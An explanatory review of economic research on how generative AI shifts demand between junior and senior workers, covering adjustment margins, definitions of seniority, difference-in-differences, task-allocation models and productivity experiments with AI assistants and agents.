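# Generative AI and the job ladder: which levels of the workforce lose demand, and how each level adjusts

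## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images on request. It came into wide use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and economists have since studied how it affects demand for workers. Much of their research concerns the job ladder, the levels, from entry-level to senior, that people in an occupation normally rise through. Junior office staff spend a lot of their time drafting, summarising, checking and writing simple code, which the software does well. If firms need fewer people for this work, they may stop hiring entry-level workers.

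Economists disagree about whether this has happened. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from the US payroll company ADP and report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen well behind that of their peers in other occupations. They describe this pattern without claiming to have isolated AI as the cause. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, report a fall in junior employment at firms that have adopted generative AI. Seniority-biased technological change is change that lowers demand for junior workers relative to senior workers.

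Others accept that young people have had a hard time but doubt that AI is the reason. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) blame the steep rise in US interest rates that began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal add remote work and over-hiring during the pandemic as possible causes in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). They think AI may also be partly responsible.

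A third position concerns how firms adjust at each level. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analyses US job advertisements and reports that firms adjust senior jobs mainly by changing which vacancies they post, and junior jobs by changing both which vacancies they post and the work those jobs involve. This is compatible with either of the other two positions on how much demand juniors have lost.

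In September 2026, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) still reported no consensus on the size of the effects or even on when they began. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because researchers use the same words for different groups of people and different kinds of decline, so the terms need careful definition.

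### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study technology usually start with tasks rather than whole jobs. *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's capability for performing tasks. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine may take over one while helping with another. In Autor's example, machines at the airport check-in desk hand out boarding passes in place of the agent, and computers let the agent quickly find a stranded passenger another flight.

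An invented accounting office, used here as an example, employs ten juniors and four seniors. Each junior enters invoices, reconciles bank statements, drafts tax returns, chases clients for missing papers and sits in on client meetings. The seniors review the returns, advise the clients and sign off on the work. Generative AI affects the junior accountant's job through its individual tasks. For example, it can draft the tax returns.

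The way tasks are grouped into jobs can also change. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) draws on theory in which firms set the boundaries of jobs by weighing the gains from specialisation against the costs of coordination. A clerk who only does reconciliations gets quick at them, but someone then has to pass the results to whoever drafts the tax return. Once drafting becomes cheap, a different grouping may suit the office better.

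Exposure, in this literature, is the share of a job's tasks that generative AI could do or greatly speed up. Wang and colleagues, using a common test, count a task as exposed if AI can at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. If three of the junior accountant's five tasks pass that test, the job has an exposure of 60%.

That 60% is a count of tasks, and some tasks take longer than others. By a widely used weighting, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed (treatment plans, records, referrals), but *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) puts those tasks at only 16% of the therapist's working time.

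A high exposure score also doesn't show whether anyone uses the technology. Autor points to the carmaker Nissan, which relied heavily on robots in Japan but far less in India, where labour was cheap, even though the robots could do the work in both places. *FAQs*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, therefore separates exposure, which measures what AI could do, from adoption, which measures signs that people are using it. Adoption can take the form of automating use, where AI does the task for the worker, such as drafting a whole tax return. It can also be complementing use, where the worker drafts the return and asks the software about an awkward rule. The exposure score may be the same in both cases, but the need for juniors could be quite different.

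### What a firm can change

A margin of adjustment is the thing a firm changes in response to a technology. Suppose that two of the office's ten juniors leave in a normal year and that the office normally replaces them. When AI starts drafting the returns, the partners have at least these options:

| Margin | What the office does | Staff a year later | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Leaves the two vacant places empty | 8 juniors, 4 seniors | Payroll, job advertisements |
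| Separations | Replaces the leavers but dismisses two other juniors | 8 juniors, 4 seniors | Payroll |
| Promotions | Replaces the leavers, promotes two juniors early and leaves their old places empty | 8 juniors, 6 seniors | Career histories |
| Job requirements | Replaces the leavers but asks for two years' experience | 10 juniors, 4 seniors | Job advertisements |
| Task content | Replaces the leavers and has juniors check AI drafts and call clients | 10 juniors, 4 seniors | Job advertisements, surveys |
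| Pay | Replaces the leavers at a lower starting salary | 10 juniors, 4 seniors | Payroll |

A count of juniors alone would show the same fall, from ten to eight, in each of the first three rows, although early promotion benefits the people promoted. It would show no change in the last three rows, even though the new experience requirement excludes graduates without experience about as effectively as a hiring freeze would. Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, report a similar change in software development, where employers asked for more experience under unchanged job titles.

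Researchers often call two of these responses hiring reallocation, which is a change in the mix of jobs that firms advertise, and job redesign, which is a change in the tasks described within the same kind of job. Suppose the office advertises two bookkeeping posts, each with an exposure of 60%. It could lower the average to 40% through reallocation, by replacing one of them with a client adviser post whose exposure is 20%, or through redesign, by rewriting the work in both bookkeeping posts until each scored 40%. A researcher who gives every occupation one fixed score will detect the reallocation but miss the redesign, which is why Wang and colleagues score each advertisement from its own text.

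### Three ways to decide who is junior

Payroll data are easy to sort by age, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues define early-career workers as those aged 22 to 25. Age is unambiguous, but sorting by it can make a hiring freeze at all levels look as if it targeted the young. Iscenko and Curto Millet show this with a hypothetical occupation that has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. Employers stop hiring at all levels for a year and dismiss nobody. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the youngest band, no new 22-year-olds join, and the band shrinks by a quarter. Older bands stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Comparing the young workers with young people in other occupations corrects for this only if hiring slowed equally in those occupations.

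Researchers who work from online résumés can instead sort workers by position. Hosseini and Lichtinger use a seven-step scale from Revelio Labs that combines the job (title, firm and industry) with the person's work history and age. They call the two lowest steps junior and the rest senior. In Revelio Labs' examples, a receivables bookkeeper is on the second step and a senior tax accountant is on the third, which puts the tax accountant in the same group as the chief financial officer. "Attorney" is also a third-step title, so a newly qualified lawyer could count as senior unless the other information lowers the score.

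Job advertisements don't include a worker's age or career history, so seniority has to be inferred from their wording. *Job seniority*, a note from Lightcast, the company that supplies much of the advertisement data, explains that its classifier marks a vacancy "Junior" or "Senior" when the title or text gives a clear indication. All other vacancies are marked "Intermediate", which the company says users can regard as unspecified. Lightcast chose accuracy over coverage, accepting that many junior posts will not be marked "Junior". This weakness affects both sides of the dispute, because Wang and colleagues rely on Lightcast's labels, as do Iscenko and Curto Millet.

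The job site Indeed defines entry level differently. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) grades vacancies by the responsibilities and training involved, regardless of job title, and classes 46% of US postings as entry-level. A software job can be entry-level on this scale and still require a degree, since a degree is the usual minimum for that occupation.

In the accounting office, these definitions pick out different people. A 24-year-old senior tax accountant is young in the payroll data but senior by title. A 45-year-old former teacher who has just started as a bookkeeper is the reverse. If the office advertises for "a bookkeeper to join a busy practice", without indicating a level, Lightcast's classifier would put the vacancy under "Intermediate", even if the partners would hire someone straight from college.

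Age and title describe people who already hold jobs, whereas a vacancy is a position that a firm intends to fill but may fill late or never. Junior vacancies can drop sharply in a year when the number of juniors at work barely changes, because most of them already had their jobs when the year began.

### Relative and absolute decline

An absolute decline means that a group has fewer people than before. A relative decline means that the group has grown less or shrunk more than a comparison group, so it can happen even while the group grows. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each start with 100 young workers, and some years later the exposed occupations have 105 and the less exposed ones have 120. Young employment in the exposed occupations has risen by 5%, but it is 12.5% lower than it would have been had it kept pace, since 105 is 87.5% of 120.

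This distinction affects how to read the best-known number in the debate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with less exposed ones. Employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and rose by about 10% in the other (0.89 divided by 1.10 is roughly 0.81). The exposed group therefore did shrink, but by much less than a fifth, and growth in the other group accounts for the rest of the gap.

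### Difference-in-differences

Most of the studies that try to establish cause compare changes. Suppose some accounting offices adopt generative AI and others do not. The adopters go from 1,200 juniors to 1,140, a fall of 5%, while the non-adopters go from 800 to 824, a rise of 3%. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first, which gives an estimated effect of −8 percentage points (−5 minus 3). Comparing the two groups only at the end would not show AI's effect, because the adopters were larger to begin with, and looking only at the adopters would attribute to AI everything else that happened in those years.

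The estimate assumes that without AI the adopters' junior employment would also have grown by 3%. This assumption, called parallel trends, can't be observed directly, but researchers can check how the two groups compared in earlier years. If they moved together for years and diverged only when the technology arrived, the assumption is somewhat more credible. If the adopters were already falling behind by 8 points a year, the estimate is not evidence of an AI effect. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, report a similar problem in job postings, where the gap between junior and senior vacancies opened in 2021–22 and shows no break when ChatGPT appeared.

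Fairlie and Wu compare recent graduates with older graduates and, separately, with young people without a degree. A slump that hit all young workers would produce a gap between recent and older graduates, but a much smaller one between recent graduates and other young people. Using both comparisons helps to distinguish a problem common to young workers from one particular to graduates.

To test whether a change is biased by seniority, economists subtract the gap for seniors from the gap for juniors. Suppose senior employment grew by 2% in the adopting offices and by 4% in the rest, a gap of −2 points. The juniors' gap was −8 points, so the part of the decline specific to juniors is −6 points. This calculation, called a triple difference, removes the effect of anything that hits all levels of a firm equally, such as the loss of a large client.

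None of these subtractions gives a total for the economy, as Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge about their own estimates. If the adopting offices cut their fees and took clients from the other offices, those offices might hire fewer juniors too. The gap between the groups would then narrow even as the total loss of junior jobs to AI grew.

### Two questions

The dispute is over two separate questions, whether generative AI moves demand up or down the ladder and whether the levels adjust through different margins. Answering one does not answer the other. The accounting office could keep its ten juniors and four seniors for years, with no shift in demand, and still change the junior job so much that this year's juniors would not recognise it. It could also lose two juniors for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers need counts by level and a believable comparison group to answer the first question,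 and evidence on what firms ask of people and what those people then do at work to answer the second, but few datasets contain both.

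## Why the same technology could raise or lower demand for juniors

Suppose AI lets a junior accountant draft a set of tax returns in 8 hours instead of 10. Her office could do the same work with fewer juniors. It could also give juniors some of the seniors' work, since they now produce more for the same pay, or cut its fees and win enough new clients to need more staff at every level. Economic models allow for any of these outcomes but differ on the conditions that lead to each.

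### Dividing the work between juniors and seniors

Hosseini and Lichtinger model a firm whose tasks vary in complexity. Seniors' advantage over juniors grows with complexity, but seniors cost more per hour. The firm gives each task to whoever does it more cheaply, so juniors do all the tasks below a threshold of complexity and seniors do the rest.

In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, generative AI then takes over the simplest tasks completely, all of which juniors had done, and makes people more productive at the remaining tasks. Hosseini and Lichtinger assume that juniors' productivity rises at least as much as seniors', based on experiments in which novices gained most. They hold wages and the firm's output fixed, so the model describes how much junior and senior labour a given amount of work requires.

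Suppose that preparing a large client's annual accounts involves ten tasks of 10 hours each. Juniors, who cost the office $50 an hour, do six of them, and seniors, who cost $60 an hour, do the other four. The office then brings in AI, which takes over two junior tasks, invoice entry and bank reconciliation, and cuts each of the remaining four junior tasks from 10 hours to 8. The office also moves the simplest senior task to a junior. Without AI, a junior would have needed 12.5 hours for it and cost $625, more than the $600 for a senior. With AI, a junior needs 10 hours and costs $500.

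Hosseini and Lichtinger call these three changes displacement, productivity and reallocation. The total change in hours at each level is their sum:

- Juniors: −20 (displacement) − 8 (productivity) + 10 (reallocation) = −18, from 60 hours to 42
- Seniors: 0 (displacement) + 0 (productivity) − 10 (reallocation) = −10, from 40 hours to 30

Displacement is the time juniors used to spend on tasks that AI has automated. It is zero for seniors because AI has automated none of their work. Productivity is the change in hours spent on the tasks each level keeps. Reallocation is the time spent on tasks that cross the threshold from seniors to juniors.

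More tasks move from seniors to juniors if AI helps juniors much more than seniors, and fewer move if seniors' advantage rises steeply with task complexity. For example, if the next most complex task, negotiating with the tax authority, would take a junior 20 hours even with AI but a senior only 10, the office will leave it with the senior.

Juniors lose a slightly larger share of their hours than seniors in this example, 30% compared with 25%. If AI also cut the seniors' three remaining tasks from 10 hours each to 9, senior hours would fall to 27, a loss of 32.5%, and demand would have shifted towards juniors. The model therefore doesn't always produce seniority-biased change. Juniors lose more when AI automates a lot of their work and few tasks move from seniors to juniors to replace it.

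### What would reverse the fall in junior hours

The productivity effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a firm can use more of one task and less of another to produce the same output. For annual accounts it is close to zero, because extra care over the tax return can't make up for a missing balance sheet. An advertising agency has more freedom, since it could run many cheaply drafted adverts in place of a few elaborate ones. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, the hours that juniors spend on each task they keep change by this ratio:

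Hours after AI ÷ hours before AI = ρ × (1 + δ)^(σ − 1)

Here σ is the elasticity and δ is juniors' productivity gain, which is 0.25 in the example because 8 hours now produce what 10 did. The term ρ is the ratio of the firm's new unit cost to its old one, raised to the power σ. It reflects the firm's shift away from junior tasks as other ways of producing the same output get cheaper.

With σ at zero the ratio is 0.8, the drop from 10 hours to 8. With σ at 1 the productivity gain drops out of the formula, and hours fall in proportion to the firm's overall costs. Above 1 the firm uses more of whatever has become cheaper, so junior hours on these tasks may rise. If σ is 2, juniors spend 13% more time on each remaining task when overall costs fall by 5%, but 20% less when they fall by 20%. Easy substitution therefore protects juniors only if AI hasn't also made everything else much cheaper, and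 automating the simplest junior tasks is one way AI lowers those other costs.

The accounting office example depends most on the assumption that output is fixed. The office would need 43% more work (60 divided by 42) to bring junior hours back to 60. The labour for one set of accounts now costs $3,900, down 28% from $5,400. If the office passed on the whole saving, clients who bought 43% more work would spend about 3% more in total. So junior hours recover if lower fees lead clients to spend a little more on accounting overall, but not if each client just pays less for the one set of accounts it needs every year. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that they leave out this kind of growth and that it could soften the fall in junior employment. The bias would remain, since seniors in the example need only 33% more work to get back to 40 hours.

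The result also depends on AI automating the simpler tasks. Suppose it took over two senior tasks instead, perhaps technical review and tax planning, while still speeding up all six junior tasks and moving one senior task down. Junior hours would fall only from 60 to 58, and senior hours from 40 to 10. Hosseini and Lichtinger rule this out for simplicity, arguing that most of the work AI can automate is routine work that juniors do. They note that seniors would face displacement too if AI automated higher-level tasks, and that the imbalance would last only as long as more of the automated tasks were junior ones.

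Firms may also cut junior hiring before the software can do the work. In a second model, Hosseini and Lichtinger include a cost of dismissing workers. A firm that expects to dismiss a new recruit next year must add that future cost, slightly discounted, to the cost of hiring the person today. With a dismissal cost of $8,000, a recruit on a $50,000 salary effectively costs nearly $58,000, so the firm hires less now. If it has overestimated the technology, the fall in hiring may be temporary.

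### Who gets the experts' time

Hosseini and Lichtinger take the division into juniors and seniors as given. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, explained why a firm would have levels at all. Matching each problem with someone who knows how to solve it is costly, so production workers learn to handle the common or easy problems and pass the exceptions up to specialists.

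Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to this hierarchy. In their model, each person can solve some share of problems alone. People who know less become workers, who take on jobs and ask for help when they get stuck, while people who know more become solvers, who answer the workers' questions. Answering takes time, which limits how many workers a solver can support. If answering a question takes half as long as doing a job, one solver can support five workers who each solve 60% of problems alone, or ten who each solve 80%.

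AI can enter at either level. Ide and Talamàs call it autonomous if it can do jobs itself as well as give advice, and non-autonomous if it can only advise. They call it basic if it can solve the same problems as someone who was a worker before AI arrived, and advanced if it can solve the same problems as a former solver. The table shows pay calculated from their model with the values in their charts, where basic AI can solve 42.5% of problems and advanced AI 85%. Pay is measured in output, and each solved problem is worth 1.

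| AI in use | Pay of the least knowledgeable | Pay of the most knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Basic, advice only | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advanced, advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Novices lose outright only from basic autonomous AI. It competes with them for routine jobs and takes away their best advisers, because the top solvers switch to overseeing AI. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of investment banks in which junior analysts grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that had involved the juniors. But the same technology moves stronger juniors up. With these values, anyone who can solve less than 76% of problems is a worker before AI arrives, while afterwards people who can solve more than about 53% become solvers.

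Advanced autonomous AI moves people in the opposite direction. Nobody who knows less than the AI remains a solver, so the less knowledgeable solvers go back to routine work. The least knowledgeable workers gain because they can now get good advice cheaply.

AI that only advises helps novices most. Computing power has no other use in this version of the model, so spare capacity drives its price to zero and workers keep the benefit. In both advice-only cases in the table, the top experts lose because they can't hand routine work to the AI and may have to compete with it as advisers. Total output is still higher when AI is autonomous, so regulators face a trade-off between output and equality.

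In their May 2025 revision of the paper, Ide and Talamàs placed most AI products between the two extremes. Their example was legal software that reviews contracts but can't deal with clients or argue in court. Their model implies that if products become more autonomous, some of the benefit would pass from novices to experts, but sufficiently advanced AI would still leave novices better off than they would be without AI.

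These results cover roles and pay but not job losses, because Ide and Talamàs assume there is always more work than people and computers can do. In an extension where computing power exceeds the available work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. Knowledge is only a rough match for seniority, and in the model it never changes, so workers don't learn from the questions they ask. Models of training are meant to fill this gap.

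### Who is still qualified to do the job

In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, a firm can give each task to a different person. Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) instead assumes that anyone who takes a job must be able to do every task in it that a machine doesn't do, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task qualify.

Automation can raise or lower the expertise a job requires. If a machine takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise on average, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the job and pay falls. Autor and Thompson give two US examples of occupations that lost routine tasks to computers between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real pay rose from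 about $13 to $18 an hour. Inventory clerks lost the more expert part of their work, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their average real pay fell from about $14 to $12 an hour.

To see whether this holds more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They scored the expertise of each task by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. A rise in expertise of one standard deviation went with an 18% rise in pay. For a given number of tasks, a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with a fall in employment of about 5%. At a given level of expertise, a 10% increase in the number of tasks went with a 14% rise in employment. An occupation that loses simple tasks can therefore shrink both because it has less work to do and because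 fewer people are qualified to do what is left.

This evidence has some weaknesses. The word score works badly for managers, whose official task descriptions contain vague phrases such as "improve efficiency", and this is a problem for applying it to senior jobs. Autor and Thompson also assume that when the price of an occupation's output falls, demand for that output grows more than proportionally, the same condition that decides whether the accounting office's demand for junior hours recovers. They concede that without this assumption, the number of accounting clerks might have fallen simply because employers needed no more bookkeeping than before, even if there was no shortage of qualified people.

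*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) explains how one technology can raise the barriers to some occupations while making others easier to enter. The paper studies occupations rather than levels, but the argument carries over to junior posts. Suppose AI does the invoices and reconciliations, leaving a junior accountant to draft difficult returns and meet clients. A school-leaver who could once have started on invoices no longer qualifies, and the office may have to pay more for someone who does. If AI instead handled the tax rules, leaving people to chase missing papers and reassure clients, the office could recruit far more widely and pay less.

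### Telling the explanations apart

A fall in junior hiring is compatible with all of these models, so researchers can't distinguish between them using headcounts alone. They could also compare simple and complex junior work. The fall should be concentrated in simple work if AI is replacing particular tasks, but about the same in both if firms need fewer juniors only because AI makes inexperienced people more productive.

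Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, tested this on managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for more capacity in work that entry-level staff normally do. A random half read about standardised work, such as data maintenance and recurring customer enquiries. The others read about work that needed judgement, such as interpreting information or preparing individual recommendations. Managers then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring someone. The average was about 3.2 for the standardised work and roughly half a point lower for the work that needed judgement. This supports the task explanation, but the ratings are managers' predictions about a hypothetical situation, and many managers were still willing to use AI for work that needed judgement.

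Rost and Stephany also asked managers how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years. Most expected no effect, but 31% expected to hire fewer entry-level staff and 25% fewer experienced people. Only 10% expected to hire more experienced people. This counts against the idea that firms will broadly replace juniors with a combination of AI and extra seniors. The pattern looks more like the accounting example, where both levels lose hours and juniors lose somewhat more.

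Hosseini and Lichtinger's three forces affect the tasks juniors do. Displacement should remove simple tasks from junior jobs, and reallocation should add tasks that seniors used to do. They look for both changes in job advertisements at adopting firms. Finding neither would count against their explanation, even if junior employment had fallen.

Who helps whom at work can show how AI is changing the knowledge hierarchy. If AI mainly advises, juniors should ask their seniors fewer questions, and the pay gap between novices and experts should narrow. If it works autonomously at a basic level, the most expert staff should spend more time overseeing AI, and the remaining juniors should get their help from less experienced colleagues. Counting layers of management is less informative. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,100 public firms that found fewer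 layers after firms adopted AI. But quicker communication could have the same effect without any automation, because a solver who spends less time on each question can support a larger team. Ide and Talamàs find that quicker communication always pushes people down into routine work, whereas basic autonomous AI pushes them up.

Pay is the best test of the expertise argument. The number of juniors should fall in both cases, but their pay should fall or stagnate if demand for them has dropped, and rise if the job has become harder to qualify for. Average pay isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because a firm that stops hiring its weakest candidates raises the average without giving anyone a rise. Autor and Thompson ran into this problem and couldn't confidently separate higher pay for the same workers from a change in who held the jobs. A better test would compare starting pay for similarly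 qualified recruits between junior jobs that had lost their simple tasks and junior jobs that had lost their expert ones.

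## Experiments on who becomes more productive

Hosseini and Lichtinger took their assumption about juniors' productivity from experiments in which employers or researchers gave an AI tool to only some workers. When those workers are chosen at random, a later difference in output between workers with and without the tool is good evidence of its effect. Some employers instead introduce the tool in stages, and researchers compare workers who have it with similar workers who don't have it yet.

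### Assistants that make suggestions

The early experiments tested software that drafts or suggests and lets the worker decide what to use. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases, and let a random group use ChatGPT. Dell'Acqua and co-authors (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed customer-support agents at a large software company as it rolled out an early assistant that suggested replies. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three companies' trials of a tool that completes programmers' code.

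The results for the consultants and the support agents below are as Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) summarise them in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*

| Study | Workers | Average gain | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | 40% less time, 18% higher quality | Weaker writers |
| Dell'Acqua and co-authors | 758 consultants | 12% more tasks, 25% faster, quality up over 40% | Weaker consultants (43%, against 17% for stronger ones) |
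| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,172 support agents | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Novices and less skilled agents (30–34%); little change for the most experienced |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 software developers | 26% more completed tasks | Less experienced developers |

Some of these averages are imprecise. The standard error in Cui and colleagues' study is 10 percentage points, so the data are compatible with gains from 6% to 46%. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) reports an average gain of 17% across a wider set of studies, and some evidence that experiments show larger gains than less controlled comparisons. On a task chosen to be beyond AI's abilities, the consultants who used AI performed 19 percentage points worse than colleagues without it, according to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026), a running review of the research.

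A common explanation for novices' larger gains is that the software has learned good workers' methods and passes them on. People who already use those methods have less to learn, and the tool may even hinder them. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied a four-week trial in early 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, where customer service agents chat with several customers at once. Customers' ratings rose for the weaker agents but fell for the top fifth, so the gap narrowed partly because the best agents got worse. More of the top agents' customers also came back with the same problem, and these agents spent longer away from each chat when they used AI.

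The consultants' results compare people by their earlier performance rather than their experience, so a mediocre consultant with ten years' experience would count among those who gained most. The evidence on experience comes mainly from customer support and programming. In another programming study in Imas's review, at the Chinese financial company Ant Group, junior staff produced more code with an AI assistant, while the effect on senior staff was not statistically significant.

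### Does the pattern hold with newer models?

Cruces and colleagues tested how GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, affected the performance of 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. Each received an email and a report from a fictional boss and had to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. AI raised the less educated group's score by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.83, which cut the gap to 0.14. On average, less educated people with AI outscored more educated people without it by about 0.7 standard deviations.

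This is strong evidence that AI still narrows gaps on a set task. It is weaker evidence about seniority, because the task took about 20 minutes and needed no knowledge of a particular firm or industry, which is much of what senior staff offer. The gap also widened again when participants answered follow-up questions without AI. Among those who had been able to use it earlier, the less educated trailed the more educated by 0.20 standard deviations.

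Doing a task well with AI doesn't always teach people to do it themselves. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, which Imas summarises, 52 software engineers worked with an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, and AI saved them only about two minutes. Engineers who used it mainly to ask for explanations did much better on the quiz than those who let it write the code. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had participants study a technical subject with or without AI. Skill at getting useful answers from AI and checking them predicted who gained, but grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked this skill gained little or even did worse with AI.

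### When experienced people gain more

Otis and co-authors gave a random group of 640 Kenyan business owners an adviser based on GPT-4. Revenue didn't change on average, but it rose by about 15% for owners whose businesses were already doing well and fell by about 8% for those who were already struggling. The struggling owners got advice that was no worse, but they had asked about harder and more open-ended problems. Imas (2026), in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, takes this as a sign that AI narrows gaps between workers when an experimenter chooses the task, and can widen them when workers must choose it themselves. Google found a similar exception in its own trial of coding tools, where AI cut the time per task by 21%, with larger effects for more experienced developers, possibly because checking someone else's code takes judgement.

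Such judgement may matter more with agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied companies using an agent in Cursor, a programming tool. Their weekly additions of finished code rose by 39% relative to companies without the agent, according to RDEL's newsletter summary, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* Experienced developers accepted more of the agent's code than less experienced ones did, the reverse of the pattern with older autocomplete tools. They were also more likely to ask the agent to plan or interpret code, according to the trade publication LeadDev.

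Anthropic found a similar pattern in about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. About 15% of novices' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28–33% for people with more expertise, according to the guide *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026). But experts would probably succeed more often without an agent too, so this comparison doesn't show who gained more from using one. Anthropic also judged expertise from how people handled each task, so a senior engineer trying an unfamiliar language could count as a novice.

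There is much less randomised evidence on how the gains from agents vary with experience. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, has run two trials of AI coding tools, both with experienced programmers. In early 2025, tasks took them 19% longer with AI. In a second trial, which began that August, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 newly recruited developers took 4% less, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR (2026) thinks these estimates understate the speedup, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Neither trial included novices, so the results don't show whether they gain more than experienced programmers.

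Novices still gain more than experienced workers with newer models when AI helps with a well-defined task. With agents, experienced workers may gain more, but testing this would require a trial that gives both groups the same agent.

### AI can change the work as well as the speed

Taobao ran another trial in August 2024, this time of an agent that handled simple customer chats by itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, compared 302 workers who supervised the agent with 345 who handled every chat themselves. The supervisors had to take over about two-thirds of the agent's chats, and customers rated the simple chats 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale. But the supervisors switched away less often from the chats that the agent couldn't handle, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher. Across both kinds, chats were 3.2% shorter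 on average. This average doesn't reflect the change in the supervisors' job, which now included overseeing software and giving more attention to difficult customers.

Some of METR's developers also said they took on different kinds of tasks when they had agents. Experiments that time the same task with and without AI don't measure this change, yet the most valuable use of the tool may be work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. The ILO's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, a review from the UN's labour agency, reports that in some workplaces AI has let less experienced staff do tasks previously reserved for specialists. Tasks could therefore move down the ladder, as is possible in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, but employers might not want more juniors as a result.

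### Why a larger gain for juniors may not mean more junior jobs

Suppose a support centre employs ten novices, who each resolve two issues an hour for $20, and ten experienced agents, who each resolve three for $30. Each issue costs $10 to resolve. An AI assistant then raises the novices' output by a third but leaves the experienced agents' output unchanged, so the novices' cost per issue falls to $7.50.

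If anyone can handle any issue, the centre can save money by replacing its experienced agents with novices. With novices one-third more productive, about 19 of them could resolve all 50 issues an hour. But if the experienced agents handle only hard issues that novices can't resolve, the centre still needs all ten of them, and it needs only seven or eight novices instead of ten to resolve the 20 easy issues an hour. A trial would measure the same productivity gain for novices in both cases, but the centre would employ more novices in the first case and fewer in the second.

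Trials can't distinguish these cases because they hold fixed what an employer would change. Taobao used the same software to assign customers to agents throughout its 2024 trial of the AI assistant, so managers didn't give harder customers to juniors who had become more capable. In Cruces and colleagues' experiment, everyone did the same task alone, and nobody was hiring. Such trials measure how much more a person produces in a given role, but not how many people the employer would want in that role a year later. They also reveal little about displacement, because an assistant that helps an agent answer customers is a different product from one that answers customers without an agent.

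### Trials that let firms respond

To measure the effect on demand for labour, a trial would have to randomise AI across firms, or across branches that do their own hiring. Randomising individual workers isn't enough, because a manager makes one hiring plan for the whole team. Managers would need to be free to change hiring, team sizes, pay and the division of tasks, and researchers would have to count juniors and seniors for long enough to see vacancies go unfilled. Giving AI only to juniors at some firms and only to seniors at others would help show which group's productivity was changing demand. Measuring the total effect, including any jobs lost at competitors, would require randomising whole local markets.

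In an experiment with Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, 776 participants developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. This suggests the company could use smaller teams for this kind of work, but the experiment didn't test whether managers would do so, or whether they would keep the junior or the senior partner.

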